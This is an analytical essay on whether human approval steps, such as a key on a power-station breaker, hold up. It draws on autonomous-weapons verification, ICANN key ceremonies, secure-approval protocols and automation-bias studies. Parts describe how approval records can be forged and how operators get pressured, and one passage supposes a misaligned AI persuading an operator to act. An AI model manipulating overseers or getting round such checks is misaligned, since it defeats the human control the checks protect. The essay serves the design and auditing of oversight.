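Ordinary logs are more useful for disproving a claim that a person acted than for proving it. If the log shows an approval from the control room at 03:10 but the door records show that the last person left at midnight, the host needs to explain the discrepancy. Approvals that always arrive a tenth of a second after the request are also suspicious. A log without such oddities is only weak evidence that a person acted, because a program can easily wait a plausible number of seconds before approving.

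### A record of every attack

Arms control researchers have designed much stronger records for armed drones and other remote-controlled vehicles. Such a vehicle may be able to attack either when an operator commands it or under the control of its own computer. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that changing from one to the other could be as simple as throwing a switch in software. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expected states to find such an inspection far too intrusive. They therefore proposed a treaty that would require a human decision for each attack, with narrow exceptions such as defence against incoming missiles. After an attack, a treaty organisation would check whether a person had made that decision.

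1. The operator and the commander each have an identity code, perhaps stored on a physical key that they must carry and that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The operator's station records what the operator sees on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the identity codes. The part from just before the operator selects a target until the order to attack is the main record, and the state keeps it.
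3. A "glass box" at the station computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. The name means that both sides know the box's hardware and software.
4. A second glass box, on the vehicle, detects the shot or missile launch. It stores the time and a hash of the vehicle's own data.
5. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its hash and time to the vehicle's glass box over the control link. Their presence there shows that the vehicle and the station were in contact.
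6. Inspectors visit periodically to copy the hashes and times and to check that the boxes work. The treaty organisation holds only these, so a thief who stole its database would learn nothing useful about the attacks.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the original record, hashes it again and compares the result with the hash it holds. It also checks that the order came before the shot.

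The organisation could use the hashes and times alone to detect a shot that no station had ordered beforehand. It would need to see the original records only to judge whether a person had given the orders.

This arrangement would suit the generator breaker. An inspector could install one sealed recorder at the key contact and another on the wire to the closing coil. If the key turned at 06:14:03 and current reached the coil at 06:14:05, the human step came first. The recorders' clocks would have to agree to well within those two seconds. If the year's records contained 200 pulses of current but only 199 turns of the key, the breaker's circuit would have received one close command without the human step. The recorders would catch a maintenance program that closed the breaker early on a Sunday morning, which 59 random tests would probably miss.

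The recorders could not reveal a bypass path that nobody had used, so the inspector would still need the wiring diagram.

### Staged videos and missing boxes

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) restates the scheme and adds practical details. "Black boxes" at the station and on the vehicle would hold the full records, which would stay under national control. States could collect the hashes on a server for the treaty organisation to download between visits. A vehicle that destroys itself when it attacks would first send its data to the station, which would compute both hashes. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

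Forgery is the most serious objection. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the box computed it, but a state that fed the box a staged video would still get a valid hash. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a command was a particular person's act is difficult. They rely on several kinds of evidence, which a forger would have to make consistent with one another. The forger would also have to prepare most of it before the attack, because the box computes the hash immediately. This preparation was harder in 2013 than it is now that software can generate convincing video. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, so the scheme's resistance to forgery is largely untested.

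Altmann suggests that the treaty organisation choose attacks to investigate either at random or when it has doubts. Random choice alone would be fairly weak. Suppose a state carried out 400 attacks in a year and staged the operator's part in eight of them. If the organisation examined 20 records at random, it would have about a 34% chance of picking at least one staged attack, and it would still have to recognise that the record was fake. It would do better to follow up the warning signs he lists, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

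Armed forces also worry about secrecy. Altmann replies that the organisation would hold only hashes during the fighting and would ask for the originals months later, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. Gubrud and Altmann would also let the state reveal only selected details. But a year-old video may still show how well a drone's camera works, and Altmann leaves open whether states would hand over the originals when asked.

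The scheme can't detect a weapon that has no glass box. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, relies on site inspections and national intelligence to find undeclared programmes, and argues that these methods should reveal any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. This is plausible for a fleet of autonomous bombers, but much less plausible for small drones that a workshop can assemble. In 2024 Altmann wrote that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, although forces might have used early models in Libya and Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier. Their maker said that AI had identified the targets.

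This is much less difficult at a power station, because its breaker stays in one place and a second connection from the generator to the grid would need heavy conductors that an inspector could see.

Altmann thinks that advance verification is practically impossible for armed vehicles, partly because a state could upload new software soon after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about inspecting a small verification zone and then watching it for changes. Altmann's pessimism is justified where software alone controls whether the weapon can fire, but it doesn't apply to a breaker with a hardwired key contact, which an inspector can examine in advance without reading any software.

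### Weapons rules without inspectors

Governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start work towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most favoured a binding agreement, but some countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

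A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had already spent three years negotiating the possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should, among other measures, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. States must also have an effective internal way to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. The draft doesn't provide for anyone outside the state to verify any of this.

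The group's July 2026 draft also required these weapons to be traceable and explainable, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A traceability rule might lead states to keep records much like Altmann's, but it wouldn't by itself oblige them to show them to anyone. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and tighter limits on other targets, but it did not propose verification.

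The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. A week later, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements at a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He mentioned human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, but not verification. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that the report should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use.

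Even if states wanted verification, Altmann's boxes would not fit such an agreement very well, because they would verify a stricter rule than the one under negotiation. The December draft would allow a weapon to choose and attack targets by itself within limits that people have set. Such an attack has no individual order to record, so the boxes could show at most who launched the weapon and with what limits.

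Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control when they met in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement provides for verification, and both could be satisfied by a mere availability claim, such as that an officer watches an automatic system and could stop it.

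### Approving through an untrusted computer

A record would be much better evidence if software could not have produced the approval in it. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out when this is possible. Their examples are online banking and internet voting, in which a person must send instructions through a computer that someone else may control.

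The model is a graph with four nodes: a person, a remote server, the person's computer and a trusted device. The device may be anything from a smart card reader to a printed sheet. The attacker controls the computer completely and can read, change or invent any message on the network. The person has no direct link to the server. People can read, compare, join and split messages and make up random values, but they can't do cryptography in their heads.

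If the person has no link to a trusted device and shares no secret with the server, no method can guarantee that a message came from the person. The computer can send anything the person could have sent, so the server can't distinguish the two. An "approve" button on a screen has this problem, however carefully its software is written.

With a trusted device, the answer depends on what the person needs. To send any message they like so that it is both secret and certainly theirs, the person must be able to enter it into the device, and the device must have a path to the server. If the message need not be secret, it is enough that:

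- a path leads from the person to the server, even through the dishonest computer;
- the person and the device have a link in at least one direction;
- the device has at least one incoming and one outgoing link.

The second set of conditions is the relevant one for a breaker, because it hardly matters if the computer can detect that the operator has approved a closing, as long as it can't forge the approval. Basin and colleagues give a method that works even though the person reads from the device but never types into it. At the power station, the server in this method would be the controller that checks approvals, and the steps would be as follows.

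1. The operator types "close the main breaker" into the ordinary computer, which passes the command to the device.
2. The device displays the command, *m*, with a code, h(*k*, *m*). It calculates the code from the command and a secret, *k*, that only the device and the controller know.
3. The operator checks the command on the device's display and copies the code into the computer.
4. The computer sends the command and the code to the controller, which calculates the code for itself and compares the two.

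If the computer changed the command before passing it on, the operator would see the wrong command on the device and withhold the code. If it changed the command afterwards, the code would not match. Basin and colleagues checked this method with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols.

Their definition of authenticity requires that the person sent the message at some earlier time, but not that the server accepts it only once. The computer could therefore save today's breaker command and its code and send them again tomorrow. To prevent this, each command needs a unique number, and the controller must reject any number it has already accepted.

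The stored codes also prove little to an inspector who distrusts the host. The controller holds the secret, so the host could use the controller to produce any number of valid codes. A signing token would give better evidence because the controller can't create the token's signatures.

A printed sheet of codes can be enough if the person only has to choose from a short list. In some internet voting schemes, each voter receives a sheet with a different random code for each candidate and types in the code for their choice. The computer has no copy of the sheet, so it can't identify the chosen candidate or switch the vote to another. An operator could have a similar sheet with one code for each closing of the breaker. But anyone who photographed the sheet could give software the codes to approve closings for the rest of the year.

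The main difficulty with using the theorems to check a host is that Basin and colleagues assume the person is honest, whereas an inspector has to consider an operator who gives the sheet to a program on the manager's orders. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents and to people who try to delegate their approvals to those agents, and proves that a trusted device outside the agent's control is necessary but not sufficient. At the station, the inspector would also want to know where the operator keeps the device, and whether a camera could read its display and a small motor could press its button. Even an honest operator with a perfect device may approve requests without thinking about them.

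### The internet's root key

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has gone further than most by guarding an important cryptographic key with both special hardware and a room full of witnesses. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers. The chain of signatures starts from this single root key. ICANN keeps copies of it at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

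About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony to sign the next three months' working keys with the root key. The company Verisign then uses the working keys to sign the root of the domain name system day to day. If the ceremonies stopped, the last signatures would expire within months, and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers.

Under the rules in force in early 2020, each site had seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who did not work for ICANN. At least three had to attend. Each officer carried a metal key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card. ICANN's staff used a separate safe for the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that held the root key and had no internet connection. The module would sign only after someone had inserted three of the site's seven cards.

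A ceremony administrator follows a published script while a witness notes the time of each step and any departure from the script. A Verisign representative reads out a hash of the request as a series of words, and the others compare it with the words on their screen. Basin and colleagues allow a person to make this sort of check, since it needs only comparison. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the video, the annotated script and the logs. An outside firm audits the arrangements every year.

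These records are far better evidence that a person acted than a list of account names. The video shows people opening boxes and inserting cards, and the crypto officers can contradict ICANN if it misreports what they did. The records can't prove that no other copy of the root key exists, so one has to trust the original ceremonies in 2010, when ICANN created the first root key in front of witnesses, and the later handling of each module and backup.

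By March 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic had stopped most of the crypto officers from travelling. ICANN held the next ceremony in El Segundo on 23 April with a few of its own staff in the room. Crypto officers had sent their metal keys to staff in tamper-evident packaging and followed the ceremony by video link. To avoid needing another ceremony that year, ICANN signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of the usual three.

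The relaxation separates several claims that the usual ceremony had made look like one.

| Possible claim about the root key | What April 2020 showed |
|---|---|
| It cannot sign unless three crypto officers are in the room | False; ICANN changed the procedure within weeks |
| It cannot sign unless three crypto officers cooperate | Not tested; the officers chose to send their keys |
| It cannot sign unless someone handles the hardware on site | Consistent with what happened; staff had to enter the site, open the safes and insert the cards |

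The crypto officers therefore attended because a written procedure required it. The hardware could detect three cards but not who had inserted them, and an ICANN employee with the right metal keys could do everything the officers usually did. An inspector who had watched forty ordinary ceremonies might easily have concluded that the system could not operate without the officers.

The officers' cooperation was harder to do without, but perhaps not by much. The smart cards were in ICANN's own safes, and a locksmith could presumably have drilled open the deposit boxes. Two months earlier, one of the El Segundo safes would not open, so a locksmith drilled it, and the February ceremony took place four days late. That delay is a rough guide to how long it would take to remove the need for the officers' consent. The work would be difficult to hide, though, because drilled boxes would show marks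 and there were cameras and auditors.

ICANN asked the officers for their metal keys when it might have drilled the boxes, and it told the public what it was doing, which suggests that it took the officers' consent seriously. But mailing a metal key is a weaker form of consent than attending, because an officer watching on video can object if something looks wrong but can't take back the smart card, as an officer in the room could. The officers also had to trust the staff not to use the metal keys again before returning them.

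The need for someone to be on site was the most reliable of the three. Because the module had no network connection, no program elsewhere could tell it to sign, and ICANN had to send people into the building during a lockdown. An inspector checking whether software alone could use the root key would find this more reassuring than the number of officers.

The longer signing period also made the system less dependent on people, though less obviously. With nine months of working keys signed in advance, the system could run three times as long before it needed anyone at the site, even though the safes, cards and module hadn't changed. Signing ten years of working keys in one afternoon would almost remove the human step. An inspector should therefore record how long each approval lasts, as well as how many people must give it.

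## When does a confirmed human step still fail to protect?

Suppose the inspection of the hypothetical power station finds that no control path reaches the generator breaker without the key, and the records show that a person turned it every time the breaker closed. The key still protects the plant only if that person would refuse a bad request. An operator who turns it whenever a lamp lights up, without judging the request, doesn't provide that protection.

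### Approval by habit

The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna algorithm flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

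Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. If the reporters were right, though, the doctor's signature was legally required but gave patients almost no protection.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably do the required checking. They miss the algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it they often make the result worse. Green argues that the policies also create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm and cite the person who checks it as a safeguard.

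Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, which is a human step much like the key. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

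The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, so most reviews still did not result in approval. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the AI's code may have improved,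 and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

Expertise helps people catch a system's errors, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other half, whose advice had no planted errors.

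Other studies found much less of a problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several of the studies with the clearest evidence of over-reliance used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. Experts doing work like their own showed much less over-reliance or none. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used AI to review court cases caught most of its mistakes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help and notes by doctors who didn't.

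Power station operators are experts with a strong interest in avoiding accidents, but they see nearly the same request at every start, and almost all of these requests are sound. None of the studies reproduces that combination, so an inspector would do better to measure the station's own operators than to use a figure from medicine or programming.

### Measuring whether anyone is paying attention

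Decision times are the easiest evidence to collect, and very short ones are strong evidence that the person isn't properly reviewing the decisions. Sometimes the inspector can estimate the average time from the total number of decisions. According to ProPublica, one Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months contain about 40 working days, so at eight hours a day the doctor had an average of less than ten seconds per claim, even if the doctor did nothing else.

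Long decision times prove much less. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers' median time to respond to a change rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, while they wrote fewer comments. The changes probably spent most of that time in a queue. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on an item both when they judged it correctly and when they did not.

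A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal. If operators refuse 3% of requests, they may have caught every bad one, or 20% may have been bad and they caught only 15% of those (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). Comparing types of request is more useful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Many commands are harmless, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

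Planted errors measure attention directly, because the inspector knows which requests are bad. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test.

At the power station, the inspector could make the operator's screen show a fault on a generator that is actually ready to connect. If the operator misses the fault and turns the key, the generator connects normally. Someone must watch the true readings throughout, because the false display could hide a real fault. A training simulator avoids that danger, but operators know that simulators produce faults and will probably be more alert than usual.

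The planted errors should vary in kind. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules, so an inspector who planted only obvious faults would overestimate the operators. Some errors should also come late in a long shift, because Anthropic's testers became much worse after 50 requests.

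A station with 200 starts a year provides little data. If its operators caught 18 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The inspector also shouldn't expect perfection. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers, whose task was to find faults, detected about a third of ten major errors. In another trial, short training courses helped reviewers only modestly.

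To find out whether habit is the cause, the inspector can compare operators with different amounts of exposure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "habituation effect" as the difference between the results when people have had an algorithm's help with every decision so far and the results when they receive it for the first time. To estimate it without bias, they recommend introducing the algorithm to different people at randomly chosen times. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use, so many published results may describe people before habit sets in.

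If the tests show that operators approve by habit, the host can rotate them or reduce the number of requests. Paying operators more for accuracy may not work, because a bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference in the study by Beck and colleagues.

### Seeing only what the machine shows

An attentive operator can still make the wrong decision if the display is wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp went out when the control system commanded a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the lamp responded to the command rather than to the valve's position. For more than two hours, the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping through the valve.

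Approval requests often omit information the person needs to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the user had to approve a command without seeing what it would do to the files. A person who approves "run setup script" has consented to whatever the script contains. An operator who reads "close main breaker" knows what will happen, but can't tell from those words whether the generator matches the grid.

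Even when the control path prevents the breaker from closing without the operator, the operator's decision may still depend entirely on the software. Whether it does depends on the information paths, which carry readings from the process to the operator. An inspector can test these much as they test the key, by drawing every route by which the operator learns the state of the generator and the grid, then deleting the control system from the drawing. If no route remains, the software can lead the operator to approve almost anything by displaying the right readings.

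The operator therefore needs an independent instrument as much as an independent switch. For the breaker, this could be an old-fashioned dial that compares the generator and grid voltages, mounted where the operator can see it from the key. It needs its own connections to both and no link to the plant network. The inspector can check the dial by feeding it a known mismatch, or by switching off the controller's displays and seeing whether it still works.

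According to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also rely on software more when they can't easily check it. It may also matter whether they see the software's answer before forming their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI was unsure of its answer. Participants who saw the AI's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. The study didn't find the same pattern when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. An operator could likewise read the dial and write down a judgement before the screen displays the controller's recommendation.

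Explaining the AI's recommendation to the person who must confirm it is a poor safeguard. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

A second opinion from other software can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors, who received an AI's advice on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes after adjusting for shared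 errors. A separate voltage sensor does not share the controller's reasoning errors.

The dial can't show whether the dispatch centre really asked for the generator, or whether a repair crew has left the turbine hall. The operator needs to check these another way, such as by calling a telephone number already on file or walking to the turbine.

### Too little time

A protective relay can detect a short circuit within a few tens of milliseconds, and the breaker usually finishes opening within about a tenth of a second. People need far longer to notice an alarm, work out its cause and choose a response. Designers of nuclear plants allow for this, and in several countries their safety analyses generally assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes of an accident. A human step can protect a plant only if

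*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(actuator) < *t*(available).

The last term on the left is easy to overlook, but a valve may need several seconds to close after the operator presses the button.

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied cases in which the warning comes too late for the planned response to work. They simulated a small factory, a chemical plant and a waterworks, and generated 517 scenarios in which someone deliberately disturbs the process before an alarm sounds. In 392 of them (76%), the plant's own recovery procedure could no longer restore it safely. The procedure ran out of time or physical room in 222 cases, and in the other 170 the remedy created a new hazard. At detection, the median time left was 5 seconds at the factory, 7 at the waterworks and 18 at the chemical plant, and the time left never exceeded 45 seconds in any scenario.

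An operator can take the correct action and still be too late to prevent an overflow. In one water tank, the alarm sounds at level 90 and the tank overflows at 100. The level is already 96 when the response begins, and it is rising by about 1.5 units a second. The inlet valve takes about three seconds to close, so the level reaches roughly 96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5 and the tank overflows.

The researchers' program searched for faults that become unrecoverable, so the 76% doesn't measure how often ordinary faults do. Two other methods, which didn't search for such cases, produced 7% and 8%. The study also didn't test human operators. A skilled operator might improvise, but that wouldn't make a valve close faster.

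Abbas and colleagues found a similar problem with the water level in a steam boiler when they analysed a real fertiliser plant offline. In the simulation, the recovery procedure started immediately but failed, and an automatic trip then shut the boiler down before it was damaged. The plant's engineers confirmed that the problem was relevant and revised their guidance to have staff intervene earlier.

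The key at the power station has a less obvious timing problem. The breaker won't close until an operator turns the key, so a delay normally costs only money. But if the generator stays matched to the grid for only ten seconds, and the controller prompts the operator when that period starts, the operator will feel pressure to turn the key before thinking. The station could ask for consent several minutes earlier and let the synchroniser time the closing. The consent should then expire if the breaker hasn't closed within a short, fixed period.

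### Persuaded, paid or ordered

Even an operator with good instruments and time to think may turn the key because a manager orders it, an outsider pays for it, or software that writes convincing messages invents an emergency. Critics conclude that a human step only adds one more person whose cooperation someone has to get. This matters most to people who hope such steps would restrain a misaligned AI, because an AI that couldn't operate the breaker might still be able to persuade the operator to do it.

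The arithmetic partly supports the critics. Suppose, for illustration, that ten operators share the key over a month of shifts, and each independently has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request. The chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If two operators had to consent, the chance that at least two of the ten would be willing is about 9%. But operators with the same employer aren't independent, and an order from that employer might persuade all ten.

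Cigna used milder pressure, giving its medical directors monthly scorecards that showed how many of these claims each had handled. One former Cigna doctor called the system "very frustrating", but the denials continued. Owners can also replace people who refuse, much as BP replaced the workers it locked out at Whiting.

Getting someone to cooperate takes time and carries risks that editing a program doesn't. If each operator has a 5% chance of agreeing, the first one approached will probably refuse, and will then know that somebody asked. That operator can warn colleagues, call the regulator or keep the message as evidence. The person who made the request can't erase the operator's memory of it, as an administrator might delete a log entry.

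Cigna's doctors rarely protected patients, if the reporting is accurate, but they knew how the system worked, and some of them eventually described it to reporters. A fully automatic system would have had fewer witnesses. But Cigna had adopted its system more than a decade before the story appeared, so witnesses may come forward far too late to prevent harm. Witnesses are more useful against a scheme that needs hundreds of improper approvals than against one that needs a breaker closed only once.

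A second key protects better if the host gives it to someone with a different employer and lets either keyholder refuse without giving a reason. Refusals should go directly to an outside body. If they go only to a plant manager who gave the order, nobody else may hear of them.

### The case against compulsory human steps

Safety engineers have a more basic objection, which is that a compulsory human step can itself cause an accident. If the fertiliser plant's boiler trip had needed an operator's approval, the boiler could have been wrecked while someone read the alarm. An operator whose approval is required is also a single point of failure. The operator may be ill, asleep, confused or on another call, and backup equipment doesn't help if all of it has to wait for the same person's approval.

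Automation may also be better than people at the judgement itself. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. The testers blocked only six that it had let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, while interrupting people dozens of times a day. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* likewise found that people working without the AI did worse than the AI on every requirement they checked.

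Green's point about false security strengthens the objection. A designer who expects a person to catch errors may leave out an automatic safeguard that would have caught more of them. After an accident, the owner can blame the operator for approving the request, even though the owner knew that hardly anyone in that position refused.

This objection is decisive for protective actions, so supporters of human steps would do better to accept it and require a person only where waiting is safe. An inspector can apply this rule by asking what would happen if nobody acted for an hour.

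| Operation | Likely result of an hour's wait | Suitable role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a breaker during a short circuit | Destroyed equipment, perhaps a fire | Able to act, but not required |
| Shutting down a boiler that is losing water | A wrecked boiler | Able to act, but not required |
| Connecting a generator to a healthy grid | Lost sales | Must consent |
| Restarting a furnace after a safety shutdown | Lost production | Must consent, after checking for gas |
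| Opening flood gates as a reservoir rises | Harmless or disastrous, depending on the inflow | Must consent below a set water level; automatic above it |

Where waiting is safe, a missing or hesitant operator leaves the plant idle but unharmed. The operator has time to check the dial, telephone the dispatch centre or wake a colleague. These operations also tend to be rare. A station that starts 200 times a year needs the key about once every two days, so turning it is less likely to become a habit than it would be with dozens of requests a day.

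A facility can also keep the automatic check when it adds a person. If the key and the sync-check relay are in series, the relay blocks a badly timed closing that the operator missed, and the operator can refuse one that is well timed but that nobody should have requested. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for AI agents that manage computer networks, with human approval as one of several independent checks that the agent can't bypass. Anthropic also advises people to review Claude's actions when those actions involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

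Connecting a generator can normally wait safely, but a delay could be dangerous during a blackout if a hospital is running out of fuel for its backup supply. The host may then ask for an emergency mode that closes the breaker without the key. If software can select that mode, the mode is a bypass path. Keeping a trained operator at the station around the clock would cost more, but it would reduce the wait to a minute or two and leave the key in the circuit.
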